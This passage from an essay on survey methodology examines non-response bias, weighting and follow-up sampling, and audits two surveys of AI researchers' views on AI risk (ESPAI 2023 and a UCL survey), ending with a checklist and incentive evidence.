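A biased survey can also get trends wrong. Both large American surveys were off by only a few points in January 2021, but their errors grew as more people got vaccinated, so they overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it rose. Bradley and colleagues point out that this can happen even if each person's willingness to respond stays the same, because the link between responding and being vaccinated can strengthen as vaccination becomes a matter of choice. Two AI surveys with identical methods and response rates could likewise misstate a trend if, between the two, concern about AI became more closely tied to interest in surveys about it.

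AI surveys are safer than national surveys in one respect. For a given ρ and response rate, the ratio of the error to the usual standard error grows with the square root of the population. At a ρ of 0.005, the error would be about 80 times the standard error in a population of 255 million American adults, but less than one standard error among 18,500 invited researchers. A weak link between concern and response therefore matters less in a survey of a small field. However, the invited researchers count as the relevant population only if they represent the field, and the topic of an AI risk survey could easily make ρ much larger than 0.005.

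### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters often try to correct for non-response by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. If women are half the population but a third of the respondents, each woman's answer counts for more.

Groves and Couper give an invented example in which weighting removes almost all of the bias. A survey of people who have left a welfare programme asks how many months they have been unemployed. At least 90% of people respond in three of the four benefit categories, but only 50% do in the fourth, whose members have been out of work the longest. The respondents' average is 3.2 months, while the true average is 3.966. Weighting the categories to their correct sizes gives 3.955. The weighting works because respondents and non-respondents in the same category have been unemployed for almost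 the same length of time.

If people in the same category respond or refuse because of their opinions, weighting by category cannot correct the resulting bias. Suppose a pollster invites 600 academics, 20% of whom are concerned about AI, and 400 company researchers, 60% of whom are. The true share of concerned people among those invited is 36%. The table shows two reasons why the survey might overstate this share.

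| Reason for uneven response | Concerned, before weighting | Concerned, after weighting by employer | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of company researchers and 10% of academics respond, whatever their views | 47% | 36% | 36% |
| 20% of concerned people and 10% of the rest respond, whoever employs them | 53% | 50% | 36% |

In the second case, weighting corrects the mix of employers but leaves too many concerned people within each group. The adjusted figure is still 14 points too high, and it may mislead people more than the raw one because the weighting seems to have removed the bias.

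Abraham, Helms and Presser (2008), in *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, found this pattern in American surveys of volunteering. The American Time Use Survey recruits from people who have already answered another government survey, so the researchers could look up what its non-respondents had said earlier. People who answered the Time Use Survey had reported much more volunteering in the earlier survey than people who didn't. The difference also appeared within demographic groups, so the standard adjustments could not remove it.

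The vaccination surveys show both the value of weighting and its limits. People with no more than a high school education make up 39% of American adults but were 21% of the Facebook sample after weighting, because its organisers did not weight by education. Less educated people were also less likely to be vaccinated, so adding education to the weights would probably have helped. But the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its survey was still off by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method, its estimate was 2 points too high. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference came from who took part.

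Weighting also reduces precision, because counting some people several times makes the result depend more heavily on a few answers. The Census Bureau's weights reduced the precision of 75,000 answers to roughly that of 16,000.

A pollster surveying AI researchers can weight responses by country, seniority or employer if those details are available for everyone invited. Weighting helps to the extent that the details are related to both responding and opinion, and as Groves and Couper note, it changes nothing if they are related only to responding. The most useful detail would probably be how interested each person already was in AI risk, but publication lists don't include that. Asking respondents about it isn't enough, because the pollster also needs to know how common that interest is among people who didn't respond, which requires going back to some of them.

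Comparisons between groups can be fairly accurate even when bias makes the overall figure badly wrong. Abraham and colleagues found that non-response inflated estimates of how much people volunteer but generally did not affect conclusions about which kinds of people volunteer. In the second row of the table above, the survey would find 33% of academics and 75% of company researchers concerned. Both figures are about 14 points too high, but the 42-point gap between them is close to the true gap of 40. This depends on concern affecting response rates similarly in both groups. If it affected only the company researchers' response rate, the survey would find 20% and 75%, overstating the gap by 15 points.

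## Auditing two large surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition appears to be the latest with published results. A journal published those results in October 2025. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, then defended the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), collected their answers in June and July 2024 and published the full paper in March 2026.

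ESPAI's headline result is a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The UCL survey's headline result is that 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Each team has criticised the other's methods, and both criticisms have some merit.

### Who received an invitation

Grace's team wrote individually to every author whose contact details they could find and who had published in the past year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2022 edition had used only NeurIPS and ICML, and authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to authors from those two.

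However, all six venues are mainstream technical ones. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the venues did not include the leading conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Someone who studies discrimination by AI systems may publish only at those conferences, so the sample probably has too few people whose main worry is the harm AI does now.

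The UCL team collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They found 165,226 different authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. This list is much broader, so the two teams mean somewhat different groups of people by "AI researchers". The UCL list includes scientists who used AI as a tool in some other field and social scientists who study AI. About 5% of respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

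O'Donovan and colleagues invited researchers at random, but those who replied were not necessarily a random sample, and they describe their method as "purposive, convenience sampling". They offered no payment, sent two reminders and ran the survey only in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the UK and 8% in China. China has a very large AI research community, so researchers in the UK were probably more willing than those in China to answer a British university.

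Grace's team worked harder to reach people who had no interest in the subject. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they offered $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. The vague invitation and the payment should both have made people's decisions to respond depend less on their interest in the topic.

### Counting responses the same way

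The published response rates are 15% for ESPAI and 7.6% for the UCL survey, but a fair comparison needs the counts behind them.

| | ESPAI 2023 | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Roughly 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 entered at least one answer (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | About 2,640 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | Varies, because most questions went to a random subset | 4,260 (4.3%) |

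The ESPAI figures don't quite match, because 2,778 is 15% of about 18,500, not of 20,000. The team probably calculated the percentage without some of the people they wrote to, perhaps because the emails bounced.

The UCL team's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The team labels it RR6, a standard rate that counts partly completed questionnaires as responses, but analysed only completed ones. The rate for completed questionnaires is 5.3%. It falls to 4.3% for the answers analysed, because the team excluded 1,058 people who finished but apparently had not ticked "yes" on a consent form. Only 3,718 people, or 3.7% of those invited, wrote anything in reply to the question that produced the headline figure of 3%.

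AI Impacts compares ESPAI's 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey, using the most generous count for its own survey and the strictest for the other. Counting only people who finished, the rates are 14% and 5.3%, so ESPAI's rate was about 2.6 times as high, not almost four times.

Completion rates also have to be compared carefully. About 70% of the people who started the UCL survey finished it, compared with 95% of those who answered at least one ESPAI question. But Grace also reports that about 15% of the people who looked at ESPAI's questions left without answering any. If UCL counted such people as having started its survey, the comparable completion rates are about 70% for UCL and 81% for ESPAI.

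Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. By that standard, ESPAI's response rate was good, and the UCL survey's was not bad for such a long list.

### Whether committed worriers produced the 5%

ESPAI's critics often suspect that people who fear an AI catastrophe were keener to take part, and that their answers account for the result. Grace thinks such people probably were keener, and some of them wrote to her to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had been invited. But she argues that there were too few of these keener people to matter.

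According to AI Impacts, 95% of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered one of three versions of the question on extinction, and 97% answered a separate question about outcomes as bad as extinction. The published tables can make the response rate look lower because Grace's team split respondents at random among the three versions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists 1,321 answers to the most general version, fewer than half the number of respondents. Grace also tried the worst case, in which everyone who left early or skipped the question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

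The same calculation helps estimate how much respondents already worried about AI could have raised the median. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave the highest probabilities in the survey and were removed, the new median would again be the original answer at about the 45th percentile, or 5%.

In her own test, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was also 5%. People who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because they are alarmed by it. The two results rule out the simplest version of the criticism, that a group of committed worriers produced the headline figure.

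Some people might still have recognised the survey and guessed what it would ask. Its first edition was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, and the 2023 invitation linked to earlier editions. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for warning about advanced AI. All the versions got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. But she was also changing other parts of the invitation, and says it was not a careful experiment.

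For the 2023 survey, her team also looked up the demographic details of many people who had not replied. Women responded at 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of the people invited, so even if their answers to a question were 20 points lower than men's, their low response rate would shift the overall result by less than one point. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their low response rate made the respondents look slightly less worried than the field as a whole.

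### Researchers who reject the exercise

None of these checks accounts for people who refused because they object to surveys of this kind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom, and he doubted that respondents were analysing the risk carefully. If many researchers reacted as he did, the survey underrepresents sceptics.

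Two other researchers in the article responded differently to the invitation. Mitchell ignored it because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because he considered the questions on extinction baseless speculation. So some critics of the survey answered it, and some people didn't answer for reasons other than criticism of it.

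Grace argues that if researchers were avoiding questions about extinction, many would also have quit the survey when they reached them, and hardly anyone did. The argument has some force, but quitting a survey is a different decision from declining to start one. Deleting an invitation takes a second, while someone halfway through the questionnaire has already put in some work and will be paid $50 for finishing.

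The people who looked at the questions and left provide a more direct test. If the 2,778 people who answered are 85% of those who looked, about 490 left without answering. If all of them would have given a probability below 5%, the true median would be the answer now at the 41st percentile, a little below the lowest point that Grace reports checking. Even this extreme assumption would not move the result very far. This test does not cover the much larger number who never opened the survey.

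There is almost no evidence about that group. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked the likely effects of such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. AI Impacts mentions 10% of non-respondents as a rough figure for how many refused because of their opinions, but it considers even that unlikely and says it would have only a small effect.

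That last claim is narrowly correct for the median. The answer at the 45th percentile is 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If 10% of non-respondents were objectors who would all have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, about 50.3% of the people invited would give 5% or more. If two in 12 non-respondents were objectors, as in the tiny poll, the share would be about 47% and the median would drop below 5%. A poll of 12 people is too small to show which figure is closer to the truth.

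More generally, the odds formula for uneven response shows how strong the selection would have to be to overturn different claims.

| Claim about everyone invited | How many times as likely to respond people at 5% or above would have to be to overturn it |
|---|---|
| At least half would give 5% or more | 1.2 |
| At least a quarter would | 3.7 |
| At least a tenth would | 11 |

Worried researchers could plausibly have been 1.2 times as likely to reply as the others, so the exact median is uncertain. A ratio of 11 is close to impossible, because with an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that about 82% of the worried researchers replied and fewer than 8% of the others did.

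Grace says she ran the survey partly to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Her data refute that claim under any reasonable assumption about who declined to take part, but they give much weaker support to headlines about what the typical researcher believes.

### How much the wording matters

Question wording, like selection, can change a survey's result, and ESPAI offers unusually good evidence of this. Grace's team assigned many questions at random, so people who saw one wording differ only by chance from people who saw another. Any large gap between the two groups' answers must come from the questions.

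Some of the gaps are very large. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

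The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew such different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. A writer can cite the same survey to claim either that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people within a generation or that they expect it to take nearly a century.

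The form of the answer also affects the forecast. The team asked some people how many years it would take for the chance of full human-level performance to reach 50%, and the forecast was 17 years. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied 34 years.

These effects are larger than most of the changes that make news. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years closer, while the 2023 forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. The change over time can still be real, because the team asked the same questions in both years. But comparing an ESPAI date with one from another survey is risky unless the wording matches.

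Answers to the questions about extinction look more stable, with medians of 5% or 10% for every version. The most general version, about AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at any time and in any way, had a median of 5%. Two other versions were narrower: one specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, and the other set a limit of 100 years. One of these had a median of 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Many respondents evidently gave rough impressions rather than worked-out probabilities.

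A larger change in question format might produce far lower numbers. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that nobody has shown the lower numbers to be more reliable. Both points are fair, but the experiment still gives a reason to read "5%" as a sign that researchers take the possibility seriously rather than as a measurement.

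### What the UCL survey's 3% counts

The UCL team asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words, so nobody had suggested extinction to them. The team then sorted 3,718 answers by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the others helped revise them into a final scheme of 51 codes. Each answer could receive up to three codes.

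With that many categories, none was likely to be large. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk made up 3.4%, less than hype (5.1%).

The scheme also separated worries that many readers would group together. Alignment and control (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under human control) accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0%, and disempowerment for 1.0%. Adding these three categories to existential risk gives 10.4%, about the same as the largest category.

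That total is an upper bound, because some answers may have carried two of these codes and not everyone who worries about alignment is thinking of extinction. One answer coded under alignment was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. Merging categories would also support the other side of the argument, since the team found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. A small minority named a catastrophe caused by AI itself however the answers are sorted, but the 3% figure depends on how finely the team divided them.

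The low response rate threatens this finding less than it threatens ESPAI's median. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent, and they report no comparison with people who didn't reply. If researchers whose main worry is extinction were half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%. For the true share to be 20%, they would have to be about a seventh as likely to answer.

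### Why both results can be true

One survey asked for a probability and the other for a single greatest worry, and ESPAI's respondents show how the two answers can be compatible. According to Grace and colleagues, 68% of them thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of all respondents also thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. If ESPAI had asked them for their single greatest worry, many would probably have named one of those.

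The UCL respondents were also optimistic, with 87% thinking that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The team did not ask them for the probability of extinction, so the results do not show whether they would have put it below 5%.

The UCL team summarised their findings for a general audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's greatest worry cannot support that headline, because the 97% would include a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction.

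News reports on ESPAI erred in the other direction, overstating the risk. Scientific American describes a run of headlines claiming that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. She also concedes that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues, which is very close to what the UCL team found.

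### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of researchers' opinions, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They also point out that ESPAI comes from an organisation with a focus on existential risk. The first complaint is a fair criticism of the headline, but less so of the survey itself. The published results show a very wide spread of forecasts, and half of respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. But a respondent who considered the whole exercise meaningless had no good way to express that in a number.

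Dietterich objected more specifically to ESPAI questions that told people to assume human-level AI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI, and a 10% chance of disaster if it happened, would answer 10% even though their overall estimate was 5%. But the general question about extinction doesn't contain this assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

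Funding is another possible source of bias, because several of AI Impacts' funders support effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly emphasized AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that about $100,000 went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. Funders had no obvious way to influence who replied, but their interests could more easily affect which questions people consider worth surveying.

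The UCL team also had a view of the debate. In their first report, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), they wrote that researchers' views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". An open question that allows only one answer helps bring out the variety of views, but it also makes any single worry look small. Asking for a probability helps show whether people rule something out, but it draws a number even from people who have never thought about one. Each design was likely to produce the kind of result its team thought was missing from the debate, though neither is dishonest.

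Grace criticises the UCL survey's methods. AI Impacts objects to the low response rate and says that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and did not explain clearly how they chose whom to survey. The 2026 paper does explain how they chose, giving the categories, the dates and the size of the list, and it attributes the exclusions to the consent form. The criticism about non-response still stands. ESPAI clearly handles non-response better, and its team has published enough for a sceptic to work out where the survey might fail.

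### A checklist for auditing a survey of experts

1. Find the list from which the organisers invited people, and think of a kind of expert who would not be on it.
2. Look for four numbers: how many people the organisers invited, how many started, how many finished and how many answers they analysed. Compare two surveys only on the same count.
3. Read the invitation if it is available. Check whether it gave away the topic, who signed it and whether it offered payment.
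4. See whether anyone compared respondents with non-respondents. If the comparison covers only traits such as gender or country, it may miss the opinions that matter.
5. Work out how much more likely one side would have to be to reply for the headline to fail. Treat a ratio of 1.2 as a warning and a ratio of 10 as reassurance.
6. Read the exact question, including anything it told people to assume, and look for a second wording that gave a different answer.
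7. If people answered in their own words, check how the team sorted the answers and whether neighbouring categories belong together.
8. Put the headline next to the question. If the headline mentions a belief that the question did not ask about, go by the question.

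## Drawing a random sample and pursuing those who do not answer

Neither ESPAI nor the UCL survey provides much evidence about the large majority of invited people who never answered. A new survey can shrink that group by inviting far fewer people and putting much more effort into getting each of them to respond.

### Drawing the sample

A surveyor starts with a list of names, but the contact details for some of them will be missing or wrong. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from publications and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 failed. About 15% of the people listed were therefore lost before they could decide whether to take part. Tracking down thousands of missing addresses one by one is impractical, but for a sample of 400 it might take an assistant a few days.

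Next she removes duplicates, because someone listed under two spellings has two chances of selection. She then draws names at random within groups, such as academics and company researchers, so that she doesn't end up with too few of either by chance. Suppose the list has 15,000 academics and 5,000 company researchers. A proportional draw of 400 would include only 100 company researchers, and if 70 of them answered, the margin of error for that group could reach 12 points. Drawing 200 from each group would cut it to about 8. She then gives each academic's answer three times the weight of each company researcher's, so that the overall result reflects the makeup of the list. This weighting makes the overall result slightly less precise.

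She also writes a contact plan before sending anything. It sets out how many reminders she will send, when she will start phoning, what she will pay and when she will stop. Without a plan, she would be tempted to chase the people she knows, or to stop when the result looks right.

As the UCL survey showed, inviting people at random does not make those who answer a random sample. Similarly, in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel consider it debatable whether the small firms that reply to business surveys still form a probability sample, since those firms in effect "opt in".

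### Four hundred invitations or twenty thousand

Suppose one pollster invites all 20,000 researchers on a list and 15% answer. Another draws 400 researchers at random from the same list and 280 answer. In both surveys, 38% of respondents are concerned about a catastrophe.

| | 20,000 invited | 400 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3,000 | 280 |
| Response rate | 15% | 70% |
| Usual margin of error | About 2 points | About 6 points |
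| Range with no assumptions about non-respondents | 5.7% to 90.7% | 26.6% to 56.6% |

The larger survey's worst-case range is almost three times as wide as the smaller survey's, even though the larger survey looks three times as precise. The smaller survey's range describes only the 400 people drawn. Extending it to all 20,000 adds 4 or 5 points of sampling error at each end, but it is still much narrower than the larger survey's range.

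A high response rate also limits how much more likely one group can be to answer than another. In the small survey, concerned researchers cannot have been more than 1.7 times as likely to answer as the others, because at that ratio all of them would have answered. In the large survey, the ratio could be 3 or 10. Some bias is still possible with a high response rate. If 82% of concerned researchers and 64% of the others answered, the small survey would report that 38% were concerned when the true figure was about 32%.

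With a 70% response rate, the small survey can also prove that most of the people invited hold a view, if 72% of respondents agree. No survey with a 15% response rate can do this, because even unanimous respondents would be a minority of those invited.

A smaller sample also leaves more money to spend on each person. At the $50 ESPAI offered each respondent, 3,000 answers would cost $150,000. The same sum would allow $375 for each of 400 people, enough for a payment and several phone calls.

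### Going back to a random few

If the first round still leaves many people silent, the pollster doesn't have to pursue them all. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a cheaper method in 1946, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. She sends everyone a cheap questionnaire, waits for the deadline, draws a random subsample of the people who didn't reply, and pursues only those, if necessary by interviewing them in person. Their answers then stand in for all the non-respondents:

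estimate = (n₁ × first-round average + n₂ × follow-up average) / n

Here n is the number of people drawn, n₁ the number who answered the first round and n₂ the number who did not.

Suppose 160 of 400 researchers answer in the first round, and 45% of them are concerned. The pollster draws 80 of the 240 non-respondents, reaches all 80, and finds that 25% are concerned. The estimate is (160 × 45% + 240 × 25%) / 400, or 33%. Each follow-up answer counts three times because it represents three of the initial non-respondents. Pooling all 240 answers (160 + 80) without weights would give 38%, and stopping after the first round would give 45%.

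Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2009), in *Estimation of Mean in Presence of Non Response Using Exponential Estimator*, give the variance of this estimate. Leaving out a small correction for the size of the population, it is:

variance = S²/n + (r − 1) × W × S₂²/n

S² is the variance of opinion in the whole population, and S₂² is the variance among people who don't respond to the first round. W is the share of such people, and r is the number of non-respondents for each one pursued. The second term is the variance added by pursuing only some of them, and it is zero when r is 1. In the example r is 3, and the margin of error is 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 if all 400 had answered.

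The method assumes that everyone in the subsample answers, which rarely happens. Suppose only 56 of the 80 do, with 25% of them concerned as before. These 56 stand for 168 of the 240 researchers who did not answer the first round, so the survey has information about 82% of the sample. Before sampling error, the worst-case range narrows by more than two-thirds, from 18%–78% after the first round to 28.5%–46.5%.

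*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a large trial of the method. A postal survey of nurses had response rates of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter form, and got answers from 91% of them.

The nurses who had not answered at first differed in background from those who had. In California, 53% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 60% of the first respondents. Yet both groups' ratings of their hospitals averaged 2.18 on a four-point scale. Burnout was the same in both groups in California, but in Pennsylvania the nurses who had not answered at first reported slightly more. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the demographic details that pollsters normally use for weighting. A later survey of nurses in four states,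 described in *Associations Between Nurse Staffing Levels and 30‐ and 60‐Day Readmissions*, got answers from 87% of 1,400 non-respondents and found no discernible bias.

These results are mildly encouraging because nurse staffing was a contested political issue in California at the time. They are weaker evidence about a subject that some invitees consider silly.

Smith says few surveys use the method because people who ignored one request tend to ignore the next, and organisers prefer to spend their money on the largest possible sample. The method can also increase error. On questions where the first round had little bias, the combined estimate had four or five times the error of the original, because it depended so heavily on a few hundred follow-up answers. Researchers could identify those questions only by doing the follow-up.

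Official statisticians sometimes follow up only a random subsample of the people who have not answered. NORC, an American survey organisation, cites the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which draws a subsample of the households that have not answered by post or phone. In early 2024 Canada's statistical agency limited phone calls in one survey to a random half of the non-respondents. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) simulated that design in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* and concluded that it could produce less bias than spreading the same budget over more people. This holds only if the people who answer after intensive follow-up are more typical than those who answer after a few emails. In the simulations, bias from unrecorded traits, such as how busy people were, remained even when everyone received the intensive follow-up.

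### An early attempt with AI experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried a follow-up of this kind in their survey of AI experts, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and how good or bad the long-run result would be.

| Group | Answered | Response rate | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
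|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

People in the first two groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised, and they were much more likely to reply. People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the overall 18% to about 12%. Neither figure describes AI experts in general, because the four groups were not sampled from a larger population.

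In the invitation, the organisers asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". They also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so sceptics could guess the organisers' interests. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

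Müller and Bostrom chose 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Of the three who answered, one expected human-level machines later than the median for their group, and two expected them earlier. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but conceded that they had too few answers to judge confidently.

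Three answers are not a reliable check on the survey. Twenty-five of the 28 people still did not answer, so the follow-up's response rate was 11%, lower than the survey's own. The three who answered were the most easily persuaded to do so, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did was probably among the other 25. Even three random answers would be too few. If half of all non-respondents were firm sceptics, a random three would include none of them one time in eight.

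### What gets professionals to answer

The nurses' survey got responses from 91% of its subsample, while Müller and Bostrom got responses from 11%, even though their form had only seven questions. One obvious difference is payment, and when respondents are paid seems to matter more than how much they are paid.

Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, emailed 280 American doctors up to six times, promising $200 for an 11-minute survey, and 20 answered. They then mailed a hand-signed letter to 200 of the others, with the same promise. The letter alone got answers from 8.8%. When it came with a $2 bill that the doctor could keep whether or not they answered, 35.6% answered. Each version of the letter went to only about 50 doctors, so these percentages are imprecise, and the novelty of a $2 bill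 may have helped.

Larger trials also found that paying people in advance gets more replies than promising to pay them later. Wiant, Geisen and colleagues (2018), in *Risks and rewards of using prepaid vs. postpaid incentive checks*, sent some cancer specialists a $50 cheque with the questionnaire and promised others the same cheque afterwards. Of those paid in advance, 41% cooperated, compared with 29% of those promised payment. Paying in advance was also about 30% cheaper, because people answered sooner and only 6% of non-respondents cashed the cheque. Among British neurologists, Kanaan, Wessely and Armstrong (2010), in *Differential effects of pre and post-payment on neurologists' response rates*, found that enclosing a book token doubled the odds of a reply, while promising one had no discernible effect.

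*Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* (2023) reviews 758 randomised trials on many kinds of people and covers other measures too. The last column of the table below converts its odds ratios into the effect on a survey that would otherwise get a 15% response rate.

| Measure | Type of survey | Odds ratio | 15% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone reminder | Postal | 1.96 | 26% |
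| Payment | Electronic | 1.88 | 25% |
| Payment in advance instead of on completion | Postal | 1.53 | 21% |
| Shorter questionnaire | Electronic | 1.51 | 21% |
| Contact before the questionnaire arrives | Postal | 1.36 | 19% |
| Personalised questionnaire | Electronic | 1.24 | 18% |

The trials' results often differed, and the true effect of phone reminders could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the size shown. Even if the effects of payment, a phone reminder and a shorter form combined in full, they would raise a 15% response rate only to about 50%. A 70% response rate from AI researchers is therefore an ambitious target. The review also found that a more interesting topic raises response, but relying on that in a survey about AI risk would add to the bias.

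Researchers may not respond to incentives as doctors do. In *Evaluating strategies to recruit health researchers to participate in online survey research*, Stevens, Cleland and colleagues (2024) tested a promised $50 and a $1,000 raffle on 400 health researchers, and neither significantly affected completion. A personal appeal for help doubled the odds that someone would open the survey. Yet when Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one pilot group of AI researchers and nothing to another, the group offered money had a substantially higher response rate. Both studies promised money rather than paying it in advance, so neither shows what advance payment would do.

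Paying in advance is practical only for small samples. *Impact of Incentives on Physician Participation in Research Surveys* rejects it as too expensive for very large mailing lists. Giving each person $50 in cash costs $20,000 for 400 people and $1 million for 20,000.

### What a random sample cannot fix

Random sampling works best with a complete list of the population. For *Registered nurses in Israel*, researchers drew 4,500 names from the health ministry's file of licensed nurses and interviewed about 3,200 of them by phone. AI has no licensing system or register of experts, and a random sample of conference authors represents only conference authors, however well the pollster carries it out.

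Some people on the list may also be unable to answer, because AI companies can forbid staff to discuss their views with outsiders. Payments and phone calls won't change that. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which could be partly due to employers' rules, though workload could also be a cause. If a quarter of the sample worked for companies that barred them from answering, the worst-case range would be 25 points wide even if everyone else replied. The pollster can at least record "not allowed to answer" separately from "not interested" and publish both counts.

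Pursuing people who do not answer also takes time. Grace's team finished collecting answers within two weeks, whereas emails alone took five months in the survey of emergency doctors. If a survey about AI takes that long, the last people to answer may differ from the first partly because the news has changed, so the pollster should publish the date of each answer.

Even a perfect sample measures only opinion. Müller and Bostrom noted that forecasts of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. A flawless survey would only have measured those forecasts more accurately.

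## Selecting and weighting experts by what their peers think of them

A random sample gives careful and careless researchers equal weight. An organiser who wants an accurate answer may prefer to hear mainly from the best people, and the obvious way to find them is to ask their colleagues. Methods of peer ranking range from asking for names to using an algorithm to compute a weight for every expert. Peer ranking is unsuitable for finding out what "most AI researchers" think, because it relies mainly on the views of researchers whom their peers admire. The case for using it depends on whether admired experts are more accurate.

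### Asking experts to name other experts

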